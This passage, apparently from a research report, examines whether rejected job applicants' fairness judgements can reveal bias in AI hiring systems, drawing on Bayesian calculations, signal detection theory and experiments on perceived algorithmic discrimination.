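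A visible sign of bias is much stronger evidence than a rejection. Suppose a chatbot asks an applicant whether she plans to have children, and 20% of systems biased against women ask something like this but only 2% of fair ones do. The likelihood ratio is 10, which raises a 10% suspicion of bias to 53%. It would take almost nine rejections to raise it that much.

### Repeated rejections and pooled reports

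If each rejection were independent evidence about the same bias, each would multiply the odds of bias by 1.3. Four rejections would raise a 10% probability of bias to 24%, and nine would raise it to 54%.

Real rejections seldom work like this. If the employers use unrelated systems, each rejection bears on a different question, since bias in a bank's software is little evidence of bias in a retailer's. If all the employers buy from one vendor, the rejections bear on the same question but are not independent, as in the pymetrics records.

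A crude model shows how this affects the evidence. Suppose that in some share of cases the four decisions are copies of a single one, and otherwise they are independent. A share of about 18% reproduces the pymetrics figure of 10% of people failing at all four positions. With that share, four rejections in the running example raise the suspicion from 10% to 17%, instead of the 24% for fully independent decisions. If the decisions were always copies, four rejections would raise it no more than one does.

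The applicant's record is also the same in all her applications. An odd gap in her employment history could lead to rejection by fair and biased systems alike, and twenty rejections would then mostly reflect the gap.

Pooling reports from different people avoids that problem. If all 100 Black applicants in the example report their results, each pass multiplies the odds of bias by 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.65 / 0.50 = 1.3. With 35 passes and 65 rejections, the odds grow by a factor of about 97, which raises a 10% probability of bias to 91%. But the calculation requires reports from the people who passed and the 50% benchmark, which comes from the white applicants' results.

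When a survey covers only rejected applicants, only the racial mix of respondents can still provide evidence of bias. With the biased system, 65 of the 165 rejected applicants are Black (39%), compared with 50 of 150 (33%) with a fair one. To interpret this six-point difference, an auditor would have to know that a third of all applicants were Black and that Black and white applicants were equally likely to respond.

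### Why people blame prejudice, or don't

Nobody multiplies odds after a rejection email. What people actually conclude depends a good deal on what the conclusion would cost them.

In *Social Stigma and Self-Esteem* (1989), Jennifer Crocker and Brenda Major described how a member of a stigmatised group who gets a bad evaluation often cannot tell whether it reflects her work or the evaluator's prejudice. Researchers call this attributional ambiguity. Most theories had predicted low self-esteem in such groups, but Crocker and Major argued that researchers rarely observe it. Branscombe, Schmitt and Harvey (1999) summarise the reasons Crocker and Major gave: people blame prejudice for bad outcomes, care less about the areas in which they do badly, and compare themselves with members of their own group.

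*Social Stigma* (Crocker, Voelkl and colleagues, 1991) reports two experiments on whether people blame prejudice for the feedback they receive. In one, 59 women received feedback from a man. Those who got negative feedback from a man with prejudiced views blamed his prejudice and felt less depressed than those who got it from an unprejudiced man. In the other, Black and white students received feedback from a white student who either could or could not see them. Black students were more likely to blame prejudice when the evaluator could see them.

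That second experiment applies poorly to software. An applicant who knows that a program used only her game scores has the same reason to rule out prejudice as the students whom the evaluator could not see. That reasoning is sound for a human evaluator, but a model can mark down Black applicants without any record of their race.

Branscombe and colleagues disputed that blaming prejudice protects people. They argued that someone who sees prejudice everywhere takes each new instance as a sign that the dominant group rejects her and will keep doing so. In their data from African Americans, seeing prejudice this way lowered well-being, although a stronger sense of belonging to their own group partly offset the effect. On this view, people have a motive not to see discrimination.

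Other research suggests that people who are discriminated against often don't see it in their own case. Faye Crosby surveyed working people in a Massachusetts suburb for *The Denial of Personal Discrimination* (1984). The women earned less than men in comparable jobs and knew that employers discriminated against women, but they hardly ever thought it had happened to them. Donald Taylor and colleagues (1990) found the same pattern, which they called the personal/group discrimination discrepancy, among Haitian and Indian women in Montreal, who reported more discrimination against their group than against themselves.

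Correct reasoning could explain part of the discrepancy. In the running example, every Black applicant could truthfully say that the system discriminates against Black people, and 50 of the 65 who were rejected could add that the discrimination made no difference to them. The discrepancy also arises partly because it is hard to see a pattern from single cases. In a 1986 experiment, Crosby and colleagues gave people figures on men's and women's pay at a company. People noticed the discrimination when the figures came as totals but tended to miss it when the same information came one case at a time, and a rejected applicant has only one case.

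Karen Ruggiero and Taylor claimed that people minimise discrimination even when warned of it. In *Coping with Discrimination* (1995), women took a test after hearing how likely the man who would supposedly grade it was to discriminate against women, from no chance to certainty. All of them failed. Only the women told that discrimination was certain blamed it more than their own answers, and at a stated chance of 75% women still mostly blamed themselves. In a 1997 paper, the two argued that self-blame preserves a feeling of control, since a person can study harder but cannot change a judge.

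These results should not be relied on alone. Ruggiero later admitted fabricating five experiments on discrimination and retracted four published studies, according to The Embassy of Good Science's *Psychologist made up sex bias results*. The 1995 experiment with Taylor cannot be among the five, because she did the fabricated work at Harvard, where The Harvard Crimson reports she was an assistant professor from 1996 to 2000. But Cheryl Kaiser and Carol Miller (2001) used a similar design and found that women did blame discrimination for a failing grade when discrimination was possible but not certain.

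Calling the women's answers "minimising" is also a problem, because it implies that they assigned less blame than was correct. A woman whose judge is probably prejudiced may also have written poor answers, and the experiment did not establish how many of the women would have failed with a fair judge.

People sometimes choose not to report discrimination they perceive. In another experiment by Kaiser and Miller, people read about a Black student who blamed a failing grade on discrimination. They saw him as a complainer, even when they knew that every judge was prejudiced. Charles Stangor and colleagues (2002) found that women and Black participants were more willing to blame discrimination in private, or in front of a member of their own group, than in front of someone from outside it. Answers to an auditor's survey would therefore depend on who respondents thought would read them.

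### Misses and false alarms

Lisa Feldman Barrett and Janet Swim put these tendencies into one framework in *Appraisals of Prejudice and Discrimination* (1998), using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. An observer can make a miss, failing to notice discrimination that occurred, or a false alarm, seeing discrimination that did not. How often she makes each mistake depends on her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell the two situations apart, and her threshold, which is how much evidence she wants before she concludes that discrimination occurred.

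Barrett and Swim argued that the threshold depends on the consequences of each mistake. A miss may leave someone blaming herself, or returning to a place that mistreats people like her. A false alarm may spoil a relationship or earn her a reputation for being oversensitive. Someone who fears misses more will reasonably have a low threshold, and someone who fears false alarms more will reasonably have a high one.

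The running example shows how much trouble this causes for an auditor. If a Black applicant said "discrimination" after every rejection and never otherwise, she would be right about 65% of the time with the biased system and wrong 50% of the time with the fair one. Signal detection theory expresses sensitivity as a distance, called d′, between two bell curves, one for each situation. The distance here is about 0.39 standard deviations, and at zero she could do no better than guess. Suppose that applicants' suspicions really do follow two such curves, and that applicants at one employer are cautious while those at another are vigilant. The share reporting discrimination would be:

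| | Fair system | Biased system |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious applicants | 5% | 10% |
| Vigilant applicants | 50% | 65% |

An auditor who got 10% from one employer and 50% from the other would pick the wrong one as biased. Going from fair to biased changes the figure by 5 or 15 points, while changing the threshold moves it by 45 or 55. More reports would make each percentage more precise but wouldn't reveal the threshold behind it.

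Comparing groups within one employer doesn't fully solve this either. Black and white applicants go through the same process, but their past experiences may give them good reason to have quite different thresholds. A before-and-after comparison at the same employer is safer, as long as applicants' thresholds haven't changed in the meantime. A single news story about the vendor could change them.

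### Suspecting a person and suspecting software

Koch-Bayram, Kaibel and colleagues (2023), in *Click to begin your digital interview*, found that people who have experienced discrimination are, if anything, slower to suspect it in software. In their first experiment, 209 American job seekers recorded answers to three interview questions, believing that a real company was testing its selection process. Some learned that an algorithm would evaluate the recording and others that a company representative would. They rated the fairness of the process 3.25 on a five-point scale with the algorithm and 3.56 with the person.

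The difference came from people who had experienced little discrimination at work, among whom the algorithm lowered the rating by 0.65 points. It made no difference among people who had experienced a lot. A second experiment, with 302 people in the UK, found a similar pattern. The rating dropped by 0.78 points in the first group and by 0.24 in the second, and the smaller drop was not statistically significant. Koch-Bayram and colleagues expected this, reasoning that people who have suffered discrimination expect more of it from human recruiters and may see software as a way to avoid it. Sex and ethnicity by themselves did not change how people reacted to the algorithm.

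The recordings never left the participants' computers, and no algorithm evaluated anyone. There was no bias to detect, yet participants' ratings still differed with their histories. An auditor could easily be reassured to find that the applicants with the most experience of discrimination had no particular complaint about a system.

Nobody in those experiments received a decision, but an unfavourable one may seem fairer when it comes from AI than from a person. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, report this effect in six experiments with 2,794 people. It apparently arises because people think of AI as unemotional. The settings included a dispute between interns and the allocation of resources at work, so the effect could differ in hiring. But the result agrees with the older finding that people examine the decision maker most closely when the decision goes against them.

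Many people believe that software is impartial. In a 2022 Pew survey that Choi and Chao cite, 54% of the people who saw racial discrimination in hiring and performance reviews as a problem thought AI would make things fairer, and 13% thought it would make them worse. In the earlier calculation, people who expect AI to be fairer start with a lower suspicion of bias. An applicant who puts the chance of bias at 3% because a computer made the decision will raise it to 3.9% after a rejection.

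People also react less strongly to discrimination by software than by a person when they know for certain that it happened. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues had people read about a technology company that hired almost no women. An external audit had traced this to the first stage of screening, where either an algorithm or a human resources specialist gave women lower ratings. Participants rated their outrage at the discrimination at 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist. They also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, which statistically accounted for the difference in outrage.

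The finding is fairly solid, though its size is uncertain. The difference in outrage was not statistically significant in an initial sample of 240, so Bigman and colleagues registered a plan to recruit more people and ended up with 770. The gap also appeared in all five further versions they ran, which covered race, age and sex. It was 0.42 standard deviations in the main study but only 0.26 in the largest of the further versions, which sampled about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Among workers at Norwegian technology firms, the gap was widest for those who rated their own knowledge of AI highest.

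Outrage at the company followed a different pattern. Before people heard of any discrimination, they were angrier at a company that used an algorithm (24 out of 100) than at one that used a person (11). Afterwards the figures were 64.5 and 60, too close to distinguish, and both groups rated the hiring process about equally unfair, at 18 and 20. Survey results could therefore depend on whether the questions are about the software or the employer.

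Later studies have similar findings on how people judge the software but different findings on how they judge the organisation. Xu, Yu and Peng (2022), in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination*, ran six experiments in China in which people wanted to punish an algorithm less than a person for the same discrimination, although the difference was only marginally significant in the first. They traced this to a belief that algorithms have less free will. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people blamed an AI system's developer and user more when the system gave a discriminatory explanation for a decision, but not the system itself.

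*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. They held a public body more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if it had bought it. Most employers buy their hiring systems. No independent team seems to have repeated the original hiring scenario exactly.

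The researchers told all these participants about the discrimination, which rejected applicants don't know about. Once participants knew, their outrage at the company rose from about 18 to 62. These studies therefore measure how people react to bias they already know about, so they don't show whether applicants can detect it.

The evidence is mixed on whether teaching people how software becomes biased makes them better judges. Choi and Chao found that reminding people of AI's potential biases narrowed its advantage over human decision makers. They also cite research in which people who expected discrimination preferred an algorithm to a human evaluator, until they learned that algorithms are trained on past human judgements.

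Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, got a different result in a study of 716 people who read about a hiring algorithm that discriminated against Black applicants. Some of them also read that algorithms learn from past human decisions and repeat the biases in them. This had little or no effect on how fair they thought the algorithm was, and most people thought it unfair either way.

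Some participants read about the history of injustice in hiring, either instead or in addition. This made White participants more critical of the algorithm, while participants from racial minorities trusted it more and rated it as fairer. Lima and colleagues suggest that a reminder of how biased people have been can make software look objective by comparison.

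## Whether fairness judgements change when the bias changes

Researchers can test whether people's fairness judgements can stand in for measured bias by changing the bias, or the opportunity for it, and seeing whether the judgements change too. Several teams have done this with online participants. Some participants were the people losing out, some played the recruiter, and others read about a system from outside. Their judgements followed the bias to some extent when they could see how the system treated other people, and hardly at all when they could not.

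### Decision-makers who cannot see race or sex

The experiments in *Reducing perceptions of discrimination* (Ruebeck, 2022) come closest to a real hiring decision. Ruebeck recruited workers on Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. The workers took quizzes, and a manager or an algorithm then assigned each of them to a harder, better-paid proofreading task or to an easier one. The decisions were real, and the managers, also Prolific participants, earned a bonus that depended on how well the workers they promoted did the harder task.

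Some managers knew each worker's race, sex, quiz scores and education. Others knew only the scores and education, and the algorithm used only these to predict performance. Both kinds of manager and the algorithm judged every worker, but only one randomly chosen decision took effect. This made it possible to compare workers whom all three had passed over, so the groups differed only in what they had learned about the procedure.

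Workers also saw profiles of three people whom the same manager or algorithm had promoted in an earlier round. Most of these people were white men, because the earlier round drew on a pool meant to resemble industries where white men are over-represented. The profiles included race and sex only if the manager had known them. Half of the workers whom the algorithm had judged saw the race and sex of the people it had promoted.

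The workers then explained in their own words what about their profile would have had to be different for them to get the harder task. An answer that mentioned race, gender, bias or discrimination counted as perceived discrimination. The plan for a second experiment, *Reducing perceptions of discrimination (follow-up to AEARCTR-0009592)* (2023), and the registration of a third, *Reducing perceptions of discrimination (follow-up to AEARCTR-0009592 and AEARCTR-0011806)* (2026), give approximate results for the first experiment.

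| Who decided | Knew workers' race and sex? | Workers saw race and sex of people promoted earlier? | Perceived discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Yes | About 40% |
| Manager | No | No | Under 1% |
| Algorithm | No | Yes | About 20% |
| Algorithm | No | No | Under 1% |

The 40% is the rate among women and men from racial minorities. White men did not perceive discrimination.

Workers in the two algorithm rows had dealt with the same algorithm, but seeing the race and sex of three people it had promoted raised perceived discrimination from almost nothing to about a fifth. Three profiles are weak evidence of bias, since the workers did not know who else had been considered. If four in five of the earlier candidates were white men, an unbiased procedure would pick three white men about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

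Like the workers in the rows under 1%, a rejected applicant usually doesn't see who got through. If the 65 rejected Black applicants in the running example answered as those workers did, fewer than one of them would mention discrimination, and the same would be true if the system were fair.

Real applicants are probably more suspicious than that, because they often know something about the employer and have more at stake. The question also steered people away from discrimination by offering higher quiz scores and more education as examples of what might have helped. Some workers may have suspected bias but written about their scores instead. A direct question would surely have found suspicion of bias among more than 1% of workers, but it would also have produced more false alarms.

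Applicants may not realise that a model can be biased without any record of their race. According to Northeastern University's *Job applicants perceive AI-powered hiring process as more fair*, job candidates think better of AI hiring tools when they learn that the tools are blind to race or gender. An employer could therefore raise its model's ratings by truthfully announcing that the model ignores race, even if it still passed 35% of Black applicants and 50% of white ones.

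Perhaps the 20% of workers who saw discrimination by the blind algorithm understood this. Or they may have forgotten, or never understood, that it had no access to race and sex. The first experiment did not check what workers had understood, so it could not separate the two explanations. Ruebeck added a check to the second experiment, along with two new arms.

One of the new arms used an algorithm that took account of race and sex. Suppose that women who score three stars on the quizzes proofread as well as men who score four. A formula that ignores sex would rank these men above equally good women. Treating men's and women's scores differently can correct this error. According to the plan, such an algorithm can be less biased in reality, but workers who know only that it uses race and sex may think it is more biased.

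*Essays on the Role of Identity in Economic and Political Behavior*, Ruebeck's 2024 doctoral thesis, summarises a trial with 5,000 participants. Blinding managers and using unbiased algorithms "at best moderately" reduced perceived discrimination when minority groups remained highly under-represented among the people chosen. This suggests that workers judge fairness partly by who gets the job, which applicants can sometimes see on a company's website or in its shops.

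Representation is a poor guide to selection rates, though. Suppose an employer receives applications from 290 white people and 10 Black people, and its system passes half of each group. Only five of the 150 people who pass are Black, but the impact ratio is 1.00. Another employer receives applications from 100 white people and 500 Black people, and its system passes 50% of the white applicants and 35% of the Black applicants. More than three-quarters of those who pass are Black, but the impact ratio is 0.70. Applicants who judged fairness by representation would suspect the first employer of bias and trust the second.

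The third experiment tests the effect of representation directly. The planned sample is 3,600 white women, each of whom considers a similar woman whom a manager or an algorithm passed over for promotion. Half see that the same decision-maker previously promoted three white men, and the other half see two white men and a woman. This time the design includes several checks that participants understand the procedure, and those who don't are corrected. The June 2026 registration gives no results.

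Repeat applications are no better a sign of bias than what rejected applicants write. The thesis found that perceived discrimination made workers much less willing to do further work for the same managers. But Boring (2026) found that rejection by a blind process reduced later applications more than rejection by one that was not, particularly among women, apparently because women who cannot blame bias take the rejection as a judgement of their ability. So a fall in repeat applications from women could mean that the employer's process was biased or that the women believed it was unbiased.

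### Spotting bias by comparing applicants

Seeing applicants side by side helps people notice bias, though less than one might expect. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) had 260 German-speaking participants act as recruiters for two jobs, one managing AI projects and one in software development. For each job, participants saw eight male applicants, each with a photo, name, age, degrees, previous positions and a suitability score that supposedly came from an algorithm. They could change the scores, and then saw a final selection of two applicants.

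The applicants came in equally qualified pairs. For half the participants, the scores within each pair were almost identical. For the other half, the two applicants with Turkish names scored 10% lower than Germans with the same qualifications and never reached the final selection. At the end, participants answered a direct question about whether the algorithm had favoured German applicants.

Of the 130 participants who had seen biased scores, 54 (42%) said yes, as did 15 (12%) of the 130 who had seen unbiased scores. In signal detection theory, these rates give a d′ of about 1.0, compared with 0.39 for the applicant who knows only that she was rejected. The participants were much better at telling a biased system from a fair one, but they could see 16 applicants' qualifications and scores, and the question named the group to look for. Even with this information, more than half of those who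 saw biased scores missed the bias.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, whether the algorithm had evaluated all applicants fairly.

| Participants | Number | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Saw unbiased scores | 130 | 3.67 |
| Saw biased scores | 130 | 3.24 |
| Saw biased scores and reported bias | 54 | 2.44 |
| Saw biased scores and reported none | 76 | 3.80 |

The bias lowered the average fairness rating by 0.43 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. This is the best evidence in favour of the proxy, since the participants had to find the bias for themselves. But the whole drop came from the people who reported bias. Those who missed it rated the biased algorithm slightly higher than the other group rated the unbiased one.

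A simple calculation suggests that ratings depended on suspicion and on little else. Assume that everyone who suspects bias gives a rating of 2.44 and everyone else gives 3.80. Biased scores raised the share of people reporting bias by 30 percentage points, so the average should fall by

$$0.30 \times (3.80 - 2.44) \approx 0.41$$

which is very close to the real fall of 0.43. Now suppose that only 1% of people suspect the biased system and nobody suspects the fair one, roughly as in the experiment where workers saw nobody else's race or sex. The fall would be 0.01 × 1.36, or about 0.014 points, and no survey of one employer's applicants could detect it. The two experiments used different people and different questions, so the exact figure means little, but the true one is probably also tiny.

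People who noticed the bias rated algorithms in general at an average of 39 out of 100, compared with 51 among those who missed it. Being shown a biased algorithm did not by itself change these general ratings, which averaged about 46 in both halves of the experiment. So the people who reported bias had probably distrusted algorithms to begin with. Participants with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were less likely to report a bias, although this explained only about 5% of the variation.

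Some participants may have sensed a problem without calling it bias. Those who saw biased scores altered them about a quarter more than the other group did, and were dissatisfied with 60% of the final selections, compared with 50%. But the size of someone's corrections did not predict whether they reported bias. Most participants had no experience in human resources, and a professional recruiter might do better. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that participants may also have missed the bias because nobody had explained how the algorithm calculated the scores.

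People might learn from experience that a system is biased if it judges them many times. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) tested this by letting participants apply repeatedly to an AI model for loans and try to improve their qualifications between applications. They rated the fair model (mean 18.77, standard deviation 5.15) only 0.59 points higher than the unfair one. This difference is about 0.11 standard deviations, roughly a quarter of the effect in the recruiting experiment. Participants were also about equally willing to keep dealing with either model, whether or not it treated their own group fairly.

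### Telling people about the bias

Fairness ratings respond more reliably to bias when raters are told about it. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, that the site was testing an algorithm to decide who would earn its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. The description included the algorithm's error rates for different demographic groups, which were very similar in some versions and much higher for protected groups in others. Each worker then received a "pass" or "fail" that was actually random.

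Workers rated the algorithm as fairer when it was described as having similar error rates for every group. They also rated it as fairer when they passed, and this effect was larger, even for very biased algorithms. If the two effects add up, people who passed under a heavily biased algorithm would give it higher fairness ratings than people who failed under an unbiased one. Wang, Harper and Zhu warn that anyone evaluating an algorithm through user feedback has to allow for the effect of users' own outcomes.

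An auditor who surveyed only rejected applicants would remove the effect of passing on fairness judgements, because everyone would have the same result. The effect of the described bias would remain, but the workers in this experiment reacted to error rates printed on the screen, which real applicants don't see. Error rates also measure something different from an impact ratio, since a system that passes half of each group can still make far more mistakes about one group than the other.

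Even people who know about a disparity do not always think it unfair. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, recruited largely through university mailing lists and data science groups, about a cancer prediction system. In a typical question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three versions of a combined system: 88% accurate for both groups, 83% for both, or 88% for one and 78% for the other.

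Participants preferred a system that performed equally well for both groups when the separate models were equally accurate, or when they did not know the models' accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often saw the difference as legitimate and thought preserving it was fairer. The paper is less clear about the effect of training data. According to its abstract, people were more inclined to preserve differences that matched an imbalance in the data, but according to its introduction, they found such differences less acceptable.

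The same thing could easily happen in hiring. Someone who hears that a system passed 50% of white and 35% of Black applicants may assume that the white applicants had more experience and call the result fair. A fairness rating combines the disparity with the respondent's guess about its cause. An auditor calculates the impact ratio without assuming a cause and looks for an explanation afterwards, which may turn out to be innocent.

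In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi (2026) found that members of legally protected groups were more likely to react negatively to algorithmic discrimination when it came from unrepresentative training data or from proxy rules, which sort people by a trait that stands in for group membership. So two systems with the same impact ratio could get different fairness ratings if their bias had different sources.

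Disclosure also removes the need for a proxy, because an auditor must already have calculated the selection rates to tell applicants that a system passes fewer Black people. The applicants' ratings might still be useful for other purposes, such as learning which disparities the public finds acceptable.

### Using characteristics that people cannot change

Employers could more easily disclose which facts about applicants their software uses. These facts indicate the opportunity for bias, and applicants might be able to judge them. Estornell, Zhang and colleagues tested this with 1,404 Mechanical Turk workers in *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness* (2024). The workers labelled dog photographs by breed and learned that an algorithm would decide whether to hire them for more of this work, at extra pay.

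Each worker dealt with one of three supposed algorithms, but none of them existed and the researchers hired people at random. The simplest was said to use only performance on the labelling test. Another added eyesight and age, and the most elaborate also used the occupation and income of the worker's parents. Some workers saw accuracy figures, which were higher for the algorithms that supposedly used more information.

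An algorithm that scores people on their parents' income could clearly disadvantage anyone from a poor family. But workers with low-income parents rated it almost the same as everyone else, with differences of 0.01 to 0.08 on five-point scales. Age made little difference either. One possible reason is that nobody had told the workers how the algorithm would use the information, so those with poor parents could not know whether it counted for or against them.

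Eyesight was different, because workers who reported poor eyesight gave ratings about a point lower than the rest, a bigger gap than the one between people who were hired and people who were not. They could guess that bad eyesight would count against them in a job that involved looking at photographs, but the hiring was random, so it had not counted against them. An auditor would have suspected from this gap that the system discriminated against people with poor eyesight, although their expected impact ratio was 1.00. Among workers who were not hired, the people an auditor would survey, there were statistically significant gaps in satisfaction and in whether the decision seemed justified, but not in the fairness rating.

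Workers who got the job had little preference between the algorithms. Among workers who did not get it, those who had seen the accuracy figures were more satisfied with the algorithms that used eyesight, age and family background than with the one that used only the test. They were also more inclined to think those algorithms' decisions were justified. Estornell and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people cannot choose their age or family background.

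A pilot survey of 50 people suggests why. How fair they thought it was to use a characteristic depended strongly on whether they thought it was relevant to the work, and not at all on whether people could control it. They considered age one of the most relevant characteristics for labelling photographs. An auditor would worry about a model that scores people on age, but applicants who think age matters for the job may not object.

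The workers were less accepting when deciding whether to share money. Each received a $1 bonus and could share it with the person who had supposedly chosen the algorithm. Among workers who lost out and had not seen accuracy figures, fewer shared anything if the algorithm had used their parents' occupation and income, although their survey answers showed no clear preference. So a rating scale can miss a dislike that people express in other ways.

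The 114 participants who chose between the algorithms mostly recommended the more accurate one and mostly called it fairer too. They were in the employer's position, and their judgements depended even less on who might lose out. The experiment left out race and sex to avoid legal complications, and reactions might have been stronger if it had included them.

### Whether explanations would help

If applicants cannot see bias, showing them more of how the system works might help. An explanation is useful to an auditor if it raises fairness ratings of fair systems and lowers those of biased ones. An explanation that raises both equally may please the employer, but it does not help the auditor distinguish between them.

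A test of whether fairness judgements change with bias has to vary both the explanation and the bias. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021) ran a pilot that compared ways of explaining an automated decision and measured how fair and trustworthy people thought the system was. They reported some preliminary effects that a larger study would need to confirm. Those effects would show that explanations can change ratings, but not that they make ratings more accurate.

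The Mechanical Turk experiment by Wang, Harper and Zhu varied both the error rates and the description of how the developers had built the algorithm, and its result is encouraging. Unequal error rates lowered fairness ratings more when the description was more transparent. Outsourcing the development had a similar effect. But the workers also had the error rates, so it is unclear whether the description alone would have helped them find the bias.

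In Ruebeck's experiments, an explanation that gave no figures for other people had the opposite result. Workers were truthfully told that the algorithm used only quiz scores and education, and almost none of them suspected discrimination. The same explanation would be true of an algorithm that favoured one group because the quizzes did, so explaining what goes into a decision can reassure people about prejudice without telling them anything about results.

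### Beliefs about real employers

Each of these experiments compared a few versions of one system. An auditor comparing many employers would need ratings to be lower where the systems are more biased. None of the experiments tested this on AI hiring systems that employers use, so the link between applicants' ratings and measured bias in those systems remains an assumption.

The closest evidence is about large companies' hiring in general. *Public perceptions of discrimination at large firms*, a paper presented at Princeton, asked people to compare specific companies and used their answers to estimate how much discrimination they expected at each. It then compared these beliefs with a large correspondence study that measured how often companies replied to applicants from each group.

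Companies that people expected to favour men or women did tend to reply to them at different rates, but beliefs about race were only weakly related to the real differences. This may be because people can see whether men or women do most of the work in a shop or a warehouse, while racial differences in who gets a reply are harder to see. People expected more discrimination at selective companies, where they thought managers had less freedom in hiring, but the correspondence study found much of it at less selective ones, and found more racial discrimination where managers had more freedom.

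This is discouraging for audits of AI systems, because all the low impact ratios in the New York audits came from comparisons that involved race. Beliefs about employers seem least reliable for racial bias, which is the kind auditors are most likely to need them for.

Respondents to that survey gave their general impressions of well-known companies, and applicants who had just been through a company's hiring process might know more. But a third of respondents said they had put off applying for a job because they feared discrimination. A survey of rejected applicants would miss these people, so a company with a bad reputation might hear mainly from those who trusted it enough to apply.

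A proper test would calculate an impact ratio for each employer in a group and survey its rejected applicants. The pymetrics records cover 156 employers, which would be enough for a first attempt, but nobody surveyed the applicants.

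## What changes fairness judgements when the bias stays the same

If researchers surveyed the applicants whom those 156 employers rejected and found that fairness ratings differed between employers, bias would be only one possible reason. Employers also differ in how many applicants they pass, whether a person or a program decides, how they word a rejection, and what an applicant can do about it. Researchers have varied each of these without favouring any group, for instance by choosing at random who succeeds or by giving everyone the same answer. In those studies, an auditor who attributed the resulting changes in fairness ratings to changes in bias would be wrong.

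### Being hired or rejected

Most people think better of a process that gives them what they want, but the size of the effect can depend on who makes the decision. In the master's thesis *Applicant Reactions to Artificial Intelligence Selection Systems*, Bedemariam (2022) tested this on Mechanical Turk workers who thought they were applying for a better-paid task. They described their strengths, skills and experience. A day later, each received a message saying that either an AI system or a human resources manager had reviewed the application, and that it had succeeded or failed. The task did not exist, and Bedemariam had assigned the messages at random.

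The results cover 309 people, 191 of them Black and 118 white. The table gives their average ratings of the procedure, where a higher number means fairer.

| Message | Everyone | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rejected you | 2.74 | 2.62 | 2.99 |
| AI accepted you | 3.10 | 3.25 | 2.83 |
| Manager rejected you | 3.02 | 3.08 | 2.94 |
| Manager accepted you | 3.02 | 3.00 | 3.04 |

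Rejection did not change the average fairness rating when people were told a manager had decided, but it lowered the rating from 3.10 to 2.74 when they were told AI had. At those ratings, an employer whose AI system passes half its applicants would average 2.92, and one whose system passes a tenth would average 2.78. The second employer would look less fair only because it rejects more applicants.

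An auditor can avoid this by surveying only rejected applicants, but that would not remove the difference between Black and white participants. Among people who thought AI had rejected them, Black participants gave ratings 0.37 points lower than white participants did. An auditor would probably take that gap as a sign of racial bias, even though the rejections were random. Among people who thought a manager had rejected them, Black participants gave ratings 0.14 points higher than white participants did.

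The evidence for this racial difference is weaker than the thesis suggests. The thesis reports a p-value below 0.001 for the combined effect of race, result and reviewer, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.05. Bedemariam had predicted the pattern, partly because news reports have described AI systems that work badly for Black people. Koch-Bayram and colleagues found that people with more experience of discrimination objected less to an algorithm, but nobody in their experiments had received a decision.

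### A person or a program

The largest effect of who makes the decision comes from four studies in *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures* (Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, 2023). In one, 249 people read a job advertisement and imagined that they wanted the job and met its requirements. The researchers varied only who would screen the résumés, and participants rated the fairness of the process from 0 to 10. The average rating was 7.95 for a hiring manager, 4.97 for a manager assisted by an algorithm, and 3.79 for an algorithm alone.

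The gap between the manager and the algorithm is about 1.8 standard deviations. In the recruiting experiment with German and Turkish names, biased scores lowered fairness ratings by 0.4 standard deviations, less than a quarter as much.

Another study also varied the result of the application. Its 272 participants imagined that they had applied for a job, read an email that shortlisted or rejected them, and then learned whether a manager or an algorithm had screened the résumés. Fairness ratings were lower for the algorithm whatever the result. People shortlisted by the algorithm gave an average rating of 5.11, about the same as people rejected by the manager, while people shortlisted by the manager gave 7.30. The published test statistics imply that the decision-maker changed ratings by roughly 0.6 standard deviations and the result by roughly 0.4.

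In a study by Rebecca Baumler and Cameron Piercy, nearly 250 people completed an online application exercise. They then learned whether they had got a role they wanted, and whether an algorithm, a hiring manager, or a manager using an algorithm had decided. Their fairness ratings seemed to vary little with the decision-maker, according to the University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* (2025).

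The designs differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Lavanchy and colleagues' participants judged a process they had only read about, and they knew little about it except who did the screening. Baumler and Piercy's participants had their own performance and result to think about, which makes them more like real applicants. Lavanchy and colleagues also excluded at least a third of the people they recruited for each study for failing attention checks, although including them did not change the main result.

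Baumler and Piercy had few participants for the number of things they varied. If they divided people evenly, each decision-maker had about 80. A study with groups that size would almost always detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, so it would have detected a gap like those Lavanchy and colleagues found. It could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

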